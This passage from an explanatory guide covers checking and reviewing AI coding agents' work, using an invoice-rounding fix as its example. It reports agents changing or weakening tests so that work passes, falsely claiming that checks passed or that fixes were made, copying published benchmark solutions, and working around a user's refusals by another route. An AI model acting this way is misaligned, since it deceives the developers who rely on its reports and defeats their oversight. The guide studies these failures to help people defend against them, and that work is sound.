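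As developers gain experience, many move from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic studied this in Claude Code's usage records in February 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. According to Blockchain News, that share passes 40 percent by about 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5 percent of turns to roughly 9 percent. So experienced users still supervise the agent. Part of the rise in interruptions may be substitution, since users who no longer see approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop an action.

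Interrupting an agent works better for correcting a misunderstanding or a poor approach than for stopping a dangerous command. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent). Only 34 percent cited a risky command. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so someone watching could not have been sure of stopping it.

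A refusal can also fail if its scope is unclear. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, so the developer has to say whether a refusal covers one command or the whole approach. An agent told "Don't connect to the staging database" could still open an old copy of it, so a developer who wants to prevent that has to say something broader, such as "don't use real customer data for this task."

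## Checking whether the change works

Permissions and approval prompts limit the damage an agent can do, but checking whether the new invoice totals are right requires an oracle, meaning a test or other way to decide whether the output is correct. An oracle can reject a correct change or accept a wrong one. An agent can also report that a check passed when it didn't.

### Five checks on the invoice fix

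The order matters because a later check can mislead if someone has skipped an earlier one.

1. Reproduce the fault. Before any edit, the agent creates the first invoice from the brief and gets €3.84 instead of €3.83. If the invoice already came to €3.83, a colleague might have fixed the bug last week.
2. Run a test that fails before the change and passes after it. The two tests from the brief should fail on the old code, with €3.84 and €3.75, and pass on the new code. The failure message matters, because a test that misspells a file name also fails at first and passes once somebody corrects the spelling.
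3. Run the full suite, which now has 1,202 tests. Suppose four older invoice tests fail because they contain totals rounded line by line. The developer checks them against the accounting rule and updates the amounts. A fifth failure, say in the code for refunds, would mean that the change had broken something else.
4. Check types and security. A type checker examines code without running it and reports values of the wrong kind, such as an approximate floating-point number where the program needs an exact decimal amount. A security scan looks for passwords in the diff and for known weaknesses in any package the agent added.
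5. Observe the behavior itself. The developer opens a finished invoice. The total is €3.83, but the page still prints €0.12 of tax beside each of the three lines and €0.35 at the bottom. All 1,202 tests pass, yet a customer who adds up the column gets €0.36. Accounts has to decide whether to keep the column.

The first check matters because agents tend to edit code whether or not it needs editing. In *Confident and Wrong*, Aman Mehta (2026) applied the accepted fixes for bugs in SWE-bench Verified, then gave four models the bug reports. The right response was to change nothing, but the models edited the correct code in 60 to 90 percent of runs. This part of the study covered only ten tasks.

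For the second check, telling the agent to write a failing test first isn't enough. When Aman Mehta gave GPT-5 that instruction, its success rate went from 44.4 to 44.0 percent, and its average run grew from 10.5 steps to 17.2. GPT-5 did better on isolated bugs but worse in projects with complex test suites. Mehta suggests that in those projects, writing the test used up effort that the fix needed.

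A test the agent writes can also fail before the change and pass after it while checking for the wrong total, €3.84, so someone who knows the rule has to supply the expected amount.

An agent with a browser can do part of the fifth check itself, but the browser alone may not help much. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Achint Mehta, 2026) compared 90 runs that built the same application from one specification. First-try reliability was associated with reasoning effort, not tool access. The study was observational, so it can't rule out other explanations.

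### Three reasons not to trust a pass

A green result can be wrong for three different reasons, and each needs its own remedy.

| What went wrong | Sign in the invoice run | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The check never ran, or ran on another version | The six-minute suite finishes in four seconds, or a file changed after the run | Require 1,202 results and tie them to the exact version of the code |
| The tests were too weak | A deliberately wrong patch also passes | Add a test that the wrong patch fails |
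| The agent changed the tests or reported success falsely | The diff touches existing tests, or the log contradicts the report | Restore the original tests and run them outside the agent's control |

Jarmak notes that a test runner can finish without an error when it finds no tests, and that a chain of shell commands can hide the failure of an earlier one. The number of tests run is therefore better evidence that the check ran than the absence of an error.

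A test result applies only to the version of the code that was tested. If the suite passes at 2:10 and the agent tidies up a shared helper at 2:14, the earlier pass doesn't cover the edited code. Git gives every saved version an identifier, and the test record should include it. It is also a mistake to blame the patch when the machine running the tests has crashed. Jarmak would block the change in that case too, but record an infrastructure error and allow another run.

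**The tests were too weak.** A test can hardly fail without an assertion, the line that compares a result with its expected value. For example, a test that creates an invoice but has no assertion passes whether the total is €3.83 or €383. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) looked for this problem in 86,156 changes to test files from 33,596 pull requests by agents. They warn that a rule requiring pull requests to include test files leads people to overestimate how much has been verified.

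Even tests with good assertions can miss errors. Both new invoice tests use a 10 percent tax rate, so a patch that corrects the rounding only at that rate would pass. A third test with three lines of €1.13 at 20 percent would catch it, because the correct total is €4.07 and the patch would still use the old calculation, which gives €4.08.

Submitting useless work is another easy way to find gaps in the checks. Jarmak tested her own benchmark with a fake agent that only repeated its instructions. Some graders gave it credit, and one gave it full marks because the words that grader searched for were already in the prompt.

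**The agent changed the tests.** An agent can do this without intending to cheat, as when it updated the ledger tests in the original invoice example. It could also have skipped the failing tests or allowed a difference of one cent, which would have hidden the whole bug.

Telling an agent not to edit tests is a weak safeguard. The benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used to give that instruction, but its grading program now undoes any changes to tests before adding its own. The billing company can do the same by restoring its existing test files before the final run, keeping only the developer's updates to the four amounts. The agent can still add new tests.

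An agent can also defeat the purpose of a test without editing it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that one leading model copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Copying a working fix may be fine at a company if the license allows it, but it makes a benchmark score useless as a measure of skill.

### How often agents overstate their results

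In July 2026 the makers of the coding agent Explyt published a benchmark that examines the whole session as well as the final code. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to review the agent's commands, edits and messages. The model found unverifiable or overstated validation in 13 of 32 reviews. For instance, the agent had reported clean checks after some had failed, or claimed that the code compiled without having compiled it. In one session it announced a bug fix that wasn't in the diff.

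All 32 sessions used one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in Explyt's own harness. It worked through 16 Java scenarios twice, once with a neutral simulated user and once with an irritable one. This combination of model and harness ranked twelfth of 17 overall, so 13 in 32 isn't a general rate for coding agents.

The count also depends on what each review assesses. The 13 come from reviews of avoidable pitfalls. When the same judge, GPT-5.4, reviewed the same sessions on other criteria, it mentioned similar faults 7 times for the end result, at least 10 times for following instructions, and 16 times for how pleasant the agent was to work with. Podivilov and colleagues haven't yet published a formal study of how well the judge agrees with people.

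Other models have the problem too. Podivilov and colleagues give no comparable counts for them, but their reviews criticize GPT-5.5 for marking a task as done without reproducing the failure. *AgentSWE* (October 2026) tested agents that build other agents and found that both the builders and the agents they built claimed to have completed work when their own records showed they had not.

Relying on an agent's own claims of improvement can make the work worse. Jarmak describes an experiment by Park and Choi (2026) in which an agent claimed an improvement in each of 54 rounds, although 56 percent of the measured changes were zero or negative. A gate that relied on the agent's verdict accepted every round, which eroded the best result by 19 percent.

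Jarmak also cites a result from Aman Mehta's study, in which GPT-5 attempted each of 50 tasks five times. It submitted a patch in every run, but only 44 percent of the 250 runs passed the tests. Jarmak describes that figure as the share of tasks resolved, but it is the share of runs. Mehta didn't check what the agent said about its patches, so the study doesn't show whether any of the failed runs included a false report.

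Of GPT-5's 139 failed runs, 95 came from 19 tasks on which it submitted a patch all five times and failed each time. The five patches for a task usually resembled one another. In one task, the accepted fix removed an automatic conversion, but GPT-5 kept the conversion and added a warning about it. A developer who gets the same answer from several runs may take this as confirmation, but the agent may have misread the task in the same way each time.

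### Tests that reject correct work

Some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, so those 19 tasks may not all have been real failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 tasks (59.4 percent).

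In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that wasn't in the description. In one task, a diagram tool had to recognize type hints, but the tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent of tasks, the tests checked functionality that wasn't in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the fixes for two other bugs.

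OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so 59.4 percent isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. If every other task were sound, the 82 flawed tasks would be 16 percent of the 500. At that rate, a sample of 50 would include about eight flawed tasks. In Aman Mehta's sample, all four models failed eight tasks on every run. Those eight aren't necessarily flawed, but some of GPT-5's repeated failures may well have been correct patches. Mehta's warning that the tests can be incomplete is about wrong patches that pass, not correct patches that fail.

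In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. In one review, AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, engineers counted 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any flaws in the other 445.

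Some of Pro's tests were too strict and others too weak. In 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, weak tests were the problem engineers named most often. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the benchmark even though about 30 percent of its tasks were broken, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests help explain how, and the models may also have remembered some solutions or details from training. In the earlier audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 nearly impossible tasks, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned an unstated parameter remembered from the software's release notes.

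Both percentages describe the benchmarks as they were at the time. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a corrected edition, includes 102 revised tasks, 75 of them revised because the tests were too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* kept all 731 tasks, but engineers revised the flagged ones so that the instructions match the tests. Maintainers keep making such changes, and *TestJack* (2026) notes that an audit's results depend on which version the auditors used.

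The fault also affects SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,265 of its tasks and concluded that in 1,091 the tests rejected a reasonable alternative fix. AI models did the auditing. They had to produce an alternative fix and run the tests on it, but they also judged whether the fix was reasonable, and in 128 cases only one of the two model families upheld the verdict.

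### Tests that accept wrong work

Weak tests are harder to notice, because people rarely investigate a pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced PatchDiff, which generates tests to find differences in behavior between two patches, such as an agent's patch and the accepted human fix. The study found that patches can pass SWE-bench's tests and still behave differently from the human fix. It also found that the benchmark didn't run existing test files that the human fix hadn't modified, which inflated scores considerably.

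Two patches can behave differently without either being wrong. For example, if the task doesn't say how to handle an invoice with no lines, one patch might return zero and another might report a problem.

Later studies have rechecked old results with stronger tests. Jarmak reports that UTBoost (2025) found 345 patches that SWE-bench had wrongly counted as passing. SWE-ABS (2026) started with plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to reject them. With the new tests, 19.71 percent of previously passing patches failed, and the top score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

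The true share of wrong patches could be lower than 19.71 percent, because stricter tests may also reject correct work, as OpenAI found in its audits. It could also be higher, because patches that pass may still contain errors the tests don't check for.

### What a pass is worth

The two error rates and the quality of the agent's work together determine how far to trust a pass. Suppose that 60 percent of an agent's patches are correct, and that the tests pass 95 percent of correct patches and 30 percent of wrong ones. For 100 patches, the results would be:

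| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Wrong patches | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Of the 69 patches that pass, 57 are correct, so a patch that passes has an 83 percent chance of being correct. A patch that fails has a 90 percent chance of being wrong. These rates are invented, but the result is realistic because wrong patches make up 17 percent of the passes, not far from the 19.71 percent that SWE-ABS rejected.

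If *p* is the share of patches that are correct, *a* the pass rate for correct patches and *b* the pass rate for wrong ones, the chance that a passing patch is correct is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The next table changes one of these numbers at a time.

| Change | Chance that a passing patch is correct |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| The tests pass 99% of correct patches instead of 95% | 83% |
| The tests pass 10% of wrong patches instead of 30% | 93% |
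| The task is harder, and only 30% of patches are correct | 58% |

Rejecting fewer correct patches hardly changes how far a pass can be trusted, though it saves the developer from chasing false alarms. Catching more wrong patches helps much more. The last row shows that the same passing result deserves less trust on a hard task, which also matters to anyone who retries until an attempt passes.

The billing company doesn't know its own rates, but it can estimate *b* by having a developer write 20 plausible wrong patches for past bugs and count how many pass the tests. If six pass, the estimate is 30 percent. With so few patches, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent, but each of the six shows where a test is missing.

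### Stronger checks and their costs

**Hidden tests.** An agent that can see the tests can write code that works only for the cases they cover. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an evaluation that graded agents with hidden tests from the original human change. METR also had people assess the work, because a maintainer might not merge code that passes the tests.

For the invoice fix, the developer could hold back one example, such as five lines of €0.94 at 10 percent tax. The correct total is €5.17, but the old calculation gives €5.15. A patch that corrects totals by one cent would fail this test.

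This test takes a few minutes to write, but it must check only what the brief specifies. Requiring a function name that the brief doesn't give would repeat the mistake in the get_annotation task. Once the developer shows the agent why the test failed, the test is no longer hidden, so the next attempt needs a new one.

**Property-based tests.** A property-based test checks that a rule holds for many automatically generated inputs, whereas an ordinary test checks one example. For the invoices, a useful rule is that splitting a line in two must not change the total. Under the old calculation, one line of €2.32 has €0.23 of tax, but two lines of €1.16 have €0.24 in total. The test would find this discrepancy without anyone supplying the right total.

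It is hard to find a rule that excludes enough wrong answers. A program that omitted tax, for example, would also satisfy the splitting rule. A stronger test would generate 1,000 invoices and compare each total with the ledger's, but that works only if the ledger is right and the agent can't change it. At the suite's average of 0.3 seconds per test, 1,000 comparisons would add five minutes to a six-minute suite, so it is better to call the two calculations directly, without creating full invoices in a database.

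**An independent verifier.** Jarmak recommends dividing the work among three parties. The agent proposes a change, a separate program runs the checks in a clean environment, and another program decides whether the change can proceed. The agent then can't turn a claim of success into an accepted change. At the billing company, a server could check every pull request under these conditions:

- Run the full suite on the exact version in the pull request.
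- Require 1,202 results, with no failures and no skipped tests.
- Use the existing test files from the main version, plus the four amounts that the developer updated and the two new tests.
- Block network access and stop after 12 minutes.

Each run takes about six minutes of machine time. Somebody also has to set up the server and investigate the failures it causes. This arrangement deals with missing runs, tampering and false reports, but it doesn't improve weak tests.

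A second model could look for errors that the tests miss. In the example above, if it had the same error rates as the tests but made its mistakes independently, about 54 correct patches and 3.6 wrong ones would pass both checks. The chance that a passing patch is correct would rise from 83 to 94 percent, but the two checks together would reject about three more correct patches per hundred than the tests alone. If the second model accepted every wrong patch that the tests accept, the chance would stay at 83 percent or fall slightly.

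Models share some of their mistakes. In Aman Mehta's study, at least three of the four models submitted failing patches on every run of the same seven tasks, although faulty tests could also explain this. For the invoice fix, spending ten minutes looking at a few finished invoices with someone from accounts would be a more independent check, and might also settle what to do about the tax column.

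## Reviewing the diff

Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request and a reviewer reads the diff. Review can catch faults that no test covers, but agents now produce changes faster than many teams can read them.

### What review can find

Suppose the invoice pull request passes all 1,202 tests. It could still contain any of these faults.

| Fault | Example in the invoice diff | Why the tests pass |
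|---|---|---|
| Wrong intent | The code rounds tax once per invoice, but accounts wants it rounded once per tax rate | No test invoice has two rates |
| Needless scope | The agent renamed a variable in seven other files | Renaming changes no result |
| Poor design | The invoice module contains its own copy of the ledger's rounding code | Both copies agree today |
| Weakened tests | A refund test now accepts a difference of one cent | The weaker test passes |
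| Security fault | A leftover debugging line writes customers' tax numbers to a log file | No test reads the log |

The diff doesn't show the misleading tax column on the printed invoice because the agent never touched the file it's in. To catch problems like this, the reviewer has to look for changes the agent should have made but didn't.

The diff also doesn't show what the agent did besides editing files. If the agent had connected to the staging database and recalculated the stored totals, the diff would look the same. Wu and colleagues point out that commands and file reads can have effects that don't appear in the code. To find those effects, the reviewer needs the harness's session log, and can skim it for database connections, network addresses and files outside the project.

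Some decisions don't appear as a line in the diff. Jarmak's book opens with a reviewer who has passing tests and a compact diff but may not have seen the riskiest decisions. In the first invoice attempt, the riskiest decision was which of the two modules to treat as correct.

### A reading order for the invoice fix

Review tools often list files alphabetically rather than by risk. Suppose a pull request changes 240 lines in 11 files. Of these, 14 lines change the tax calculation, 26 change tests, 4 change the list of outside packages, and 196 rename variables. The reviewer could read the changes in that order.

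1. **Scope against the brief.** Before reading any code, the reviewer compares the list of files with the brief. The ledger is unchanged, as it should be. Nobody asked for the renaming.
2. **Changed tests.** The two new tests should expect €3.83 and €3.76, and the four updated amounts should be the ones the developer approved. The refund test wasn't among those four, and its new tolerance of one cent would hide exactly the kind of error the brief describes.
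3. **Configuration and dependencies.** The agent added a package for decimal arithmetic. That takes only four lines, but it brings in code that nobody at the company has read, and Python already includes a decimal module. The reviewer also checks here whether the agent changed the settings that determine which tests run.
4. **Risky logic.** The reviewer reads the 14 lines slowly, works through one example by hand and then tries a case the tests don't cover. An invoice might have one line of €1.14 taxed at 10 percent and one of €1.12 taxed at 20 percent. Rounding once gives €0.34 of tax, but rounding once per rate gives €0.33. The brief doesn't settle this, so the reviewer asks accounts.
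5. **The rest.** Names, comments and layout come last, and a formatting program can handle most of the layout.

By the end of step 3, the reviewer has read about 30 lines and has three reasons to send the change back. Stopping there saves time now but may lead to another round of review later. Reading the other 14 lines first is worthwhile because the question for accounts may take a day to answer.

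### When to send a change back to be split

A pull request should be split if the company might want to accept or undo its parts separately. Here the renaming belongs in its own pull request, so that the company can undo the fix and keep the renaming if the new totals cause trouble later. The fix and its tests should stay together because the reviewer needs one to judge the other.

Another good reason to split a diff is that routine edits surround a change in logic, as the 196 renamed lines do here. The number of lines matters less, since 200 renamed lines are easier to check than 14 lines of tax calculation. If the reviewer can't say in one sentence what the change is for, it probably needs splitting too.

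The evidence that smaller pull requests are more likely to be merged is suggestive at best. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that the unmerged ones tended to be larger, though the overall difference was modest. One maintainer wrote, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". But large changes often come from harder tasks, so splitting them might not have helped.

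*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares rejected pull requests from five agents with rejected ones from people. Size was the main reason for 8 of the 545 agent rejections and none of the 109 human ones. With so few cases, chance could explain the difference.

### Whether maintainers would merge code that passes

The most direct evidence on quality comes from METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models. It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by five models. The patches covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They said whether they would merge each one and gave the main reason if they wouldn't.

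The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent. Maintainers clearly don't all apply the same standard, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. A model whose patches maintainers would merge on 34 percent of tasks therefore scores 50 percent. On this scale, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were about 24 percentage points lower than scores based on tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

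Maintainers rejected patches for reasons that included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the problem. The Decoder reports that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. That fits the earlier evidence on weak tests, since the maintainers were catching wrong patches that had passed the tests.

The figure of one half may not apply to current agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each agent had one try with no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers had no automated checks to consult, which makes review harder, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the models.

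METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 27 tasks and found a valid patch among the failures for only one. With so few tasks, the true share of tasks with a valid patch among the failures could be as high as 19 percent, which would be consistent with the faulty tests OpenAI found in the same benchmark.

### Why rejection counts are hard to interpret

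Other researchers have studied pull requests that real projects rejected. Three of their studies used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by agents, so those three aren't fully independent of one another.

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests. In 38 percent, no person had meaningfully reviewed the change. Another 23 percent duplicated other work, and 17 percent failed automated checks. An incorrect implementation was the main reason for rejection in only 3 percent, but incorrect code may have been more common because more than a third of the sample received no meaningful human review.

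In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 of the rejected pull requests that had human comments. They found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7 percent, a workflow reason such as duplication or inactivity in 31.2 percent, and no visible reason in 33.1 percent. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample of 654 rejections, which includes pull requests by humans, 67.9 percent had no explanation.

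*Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, a 2026 study of 326 closed bug-fix pull requests, attributes 18.1 percent of the closures to failed tests and only 4.9 percent to maintainers who rejected a fix after review and revision.

Merges are just as hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests and found no sign of reviewer feedback or corrections in 79.1 percent of them. The code may have been fine, or the reviewer may have merged it without looking closely. The maintainers in METR's smaller study had to examine each patch and justify a rejection, so that study is the better guide to quality.

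### What flat merge and revert rates show

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early-2025 average of 21.2.

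The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. The table applies them to every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025. The later figures are approximate.

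| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 150 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |

So people were commenting on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes went through with no human review.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 percent. The share of reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. This is decent evidence against a sudden, large increase in changes so bad that people noticed and removed them.

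The merge rate shows little about the quality of changes when the standard of review has also changed, since a team that approves everything unread will have a high merge rate. The revert rate is more informative, but it only counts faults that somebody notices. Suppose a company makes 100 changes, 4 of them faulty, and notices and reverts half of the faulty ones. Later it makes 310 changes, 8 percent of them faulty, and notices and reverts only a quarter of those. The revert rate is 2 percent both times, but the number of unnoticed faults rises from 2 to about 19.

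Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. They also say that their measures don't cover incidents or maintainability, so the study can't rule out a decline in quality.

The decline in human review may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organizations that develop AI and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no traceable AI use. The rate for those with traceable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting by contributor removed the gap. A few very active contributors may therefore account for much of the gap.

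Studies also disagree about how quickly AI-written pull requests are merged. At He and colleagues' company, they took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that open-source projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, and suggests that agents may get narrower tasks. Less review could be another reason, since *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

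### Ten reviews a day and twenty arrivals

Suppose the billing company's agents open 20 pull requests a day, and its developers can carefully review ten, at half an hour each. After five working days, 50 pull requests are waiting. After 20, 200 are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait another 20 working days for review. By then, other merges may have changed the same code.

The company can hold off on new agent tasks while more than ten pull requests are waiting for review, so that fewer arrive. This is the simplest remedy, and it sacrifices less than it seems to, because a finished change doesn't help customers until somebody merges it. If the company wants all twenty pull requests, it has to spend less time reviewing some of them.

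A team with five hours to review twenty changes could read every line and spend 15 minutes on each change, or it could sort the changes by risk. If five are risky because they affect money, logins, stored data or dependencies, the team could use the same five hours to spend 45 minutes on each of those and 5 minutes on each of the others.

How long to spend on a review depends on what the faults cost and what share of them each length of review catches. As an invented example, suppose that a month's changes contain 20 serious faults costing €1,000 each and 20 minor ones costing €50 each. Suppose also that a 45-minute review catches 70 percent of faults, a 15-minute review 40 percent and a 5-minute review 15 percent.

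| Method | Serious faults missed | Minor faults missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change gets 15 minutes | 12 | 12 | €12,600 |
| Sorted by risk, all serious faults in risky changes | 6 | 17 | €6,850 |
| Sorted by risk, a quarter of serious faults in "routine" changes | 8.75 | 17 | €9,600 |
| Sorted by risk, half of serious faults in "routine" changes | 11.5 | 17 | €12,350 |

Sorting changes by risk is the better approach until about half of the serious faults are in changes the company labeled routine. The label should therefore depend on which files a change touches, not on how the agent describes it. The company can also pick one routine change a day at random and give it a full review. If reviewers keep finding serious faults in these changes, the sorting rule is wrong.

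Reading every line still makes sense for a small, critical part of the program, such as the tax calculation. It also helps colleagues stay familiar with the code, a benefit not included in the table.

Jarmak suggests giving each kind of check to the simplest mechanism that can do it. For instance, a script can flag changed tests and new packages, which leaves the reviewer more time for intent and design. Jarmak and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and setting targets for how much and how closely people review.

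### What AI reviewers find and miss

Many teams now have a second model read the diff. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested how well this works by tracing 584 known bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them and having AI reviewers examine those pull requests. The best of eight review agents found about a third of the bugs, while Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 percent.

Catching a third of these bugs is useful because the projects had already merged them. But two out of three still get through, so an AI reviewer can add to a careful human review but can't replace it. The rate on a company's own code could be lower, since these bugs are public and models may remember some of them. However, the detection score covers only the known bug, so a reviewer that finds a different real fault gets no credit in that score. Language models also did the grading.

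False alarms are the other problem. The earlier *CR-Bench* (2026) found that review agents either keep their comments accurate but miss serious faults, or catch more faults but add a lot of noise. Engineers who used such tools said the noise slowed them down. Both versions of the benchmark therefore also measure the share of comments a developer can act on.

If an AI reviewer leaves five comments on each of the company's twenty daily pull requests and 40 percent of the comments are useful, developers have 60 useless comments to dismiss a day. At two minutes each, that takes two of their five hours. The company could ask the reviewer to comment only when it can give an input that produces a wrong result.

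An AI reviewer may also repeat the coding agent's mistake, since calling an agent "the reviewer" in its prompt doesn't give it new evidence. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product, runs its coding agents. It warns that a reviewer with the same premise and context as the agent that wrote the code may just restate that agent's conclusion, and calls this correlated review.

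In the invoice example, the first agent decided that the ledger was wrong. Suppose a second copy of the same model reviews the diff along with the first agent's summary, "Fixed the ledger so that it matches the invoices." The second copy has no more evidence that the ledger was wrong than the first agent had. It confirms that the two modules now agree, then approves the change.

A different model might not rely on the summary, but it would still lack the accounting rule, so supplying the rule would help more. The developer could leave out the agent's summary, give the reviewer the rule and the three €1.16 lines, and ask for the correct total before showing the diff. The reviewer would then calculate €3.83 and see that the change produces €3.84.

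MewDesign's review agent works from the live diff, the test results and an approved plan, rather than the builder's summary, so errors in that summary don't affect the review. But if the plan is wrong, the builder and the reviewer both follow it. The main protection against a wrong premise is that a person has to approve each plan.

### Why an approval must apply to one exact version

An approval, like a test result, covers only one version of the code. Suppose a colleague approves the invoice fix but asks for a clearer comment, and the agent's next version also tries to simplify the to_cents helper. Merging on the earlier approval would let in the helper change without review.

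MewDesign prevents this by treating an approval as a record that someone can use once. It names the person, the action, the target and the exact version, and becomes invalid as soon as the version changes. Pang and colleagues describe an afternoon in July 2026 when this happened:

1. At 13:52, a person approved one exact version for the test environment. By 14:16, the system had confirmed that this version was running there.
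2. At 14:59, further review led to a new version. The old approval and test evidence no longer counted.
3. At 15:56, the review agent found that the automated checks for the replacement still referred to an earlier state of the branches. It stopped instead of accepting the green results.

The last step matters because a pull request can become outdated even if nobody edits it. If a colleague merges a change to the shared helper in the meantime, merging the reviewed diff will produce a different program from the one the reviewer had in mind.

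This is one episode at one company, reported by its own staff from about three days of records, with no comparison group. It shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it prevents harm. Pang and colleagues also acknowledge that the version can still change between the final check and the system's next action.

Strict approval rules also cause delays. In the same case, a person's first approval of the plan didn't count because the message contained extra words, so the work waited about two hours for a reply with the exact wording.

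The billing company can avoid most of the delay. GitHub can automatically withdraw approvals when somebody pushes a new version, and block the merge until someone approves that version. The colleague then needs to read only what changed since 11:00. A reworded comment takes seconds to approve again, and the change to `to_cents` would be easy to spot.

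## Finding out why an attempt failed

In the original invoice example, the agent's change passed the tests and the review but made the ledger as wrong as the invoices. Before retrying, the developer should find out why the first attempt failed, because a missing fact, a broken test machine and a weak model need different remedies.

### A procedure for the invoice example

Suppose the session log has 31 steps, each with a tool call or message. These are the ones that matter:

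| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 3 | Searched for "round" and found both modules |
| 9 | Read the invoice code and the ledger code |
| 12 | Concluded that the ledger rounds too late, and decided to change it |
| 14 | Edited the ledger |
| 18 | Ran the ledger tests, three of which failed because they expected €3.83 |
| 20 | Changed the three expected values |
| 27 | Ran the full suite, which passed |
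| 31 | Reported that the bug was fixed |

1. **Confirm that the environment worked.** The developer goes back to the version the agent started from and runs the suite in the same setup. If 1,200 tests pass in six minutes, the machine and the installed packages are probably fine. It is also worth running a fix that is known to be correct, because if that fails too, the agent wasn't the problem.
2. **Find the first wrong step.** The last visible error is at step 18, where three tests fail. A developer who started there might forbid the agent to edit tests, but the wrong ledger code would still be in place. Working backward from the wrong line in the diff leads to step 14 and then to step 12.
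3. **Ask whether the agent had the information it needed, and used it.** Jarmak separates several points at which this can go wrong. Did the accounting rule exist anywhere the agent could reach? Did the agent or the harness fetch it? Was it still in the context window at step 12, and was it clear enough to settle the question? Did the agent act on it? Here the answer to the first question is no, so the others don't arise.
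4. **Change one thing and rerun.** The developer adds the sentence "Accounts rounds tax once, on the sum of the lines" and keeps the model, the harness and the starting version the same. The €3.83 and €3.76 tests decide the result, but the agent doesn't see them, since they would give it a second new piece of information.

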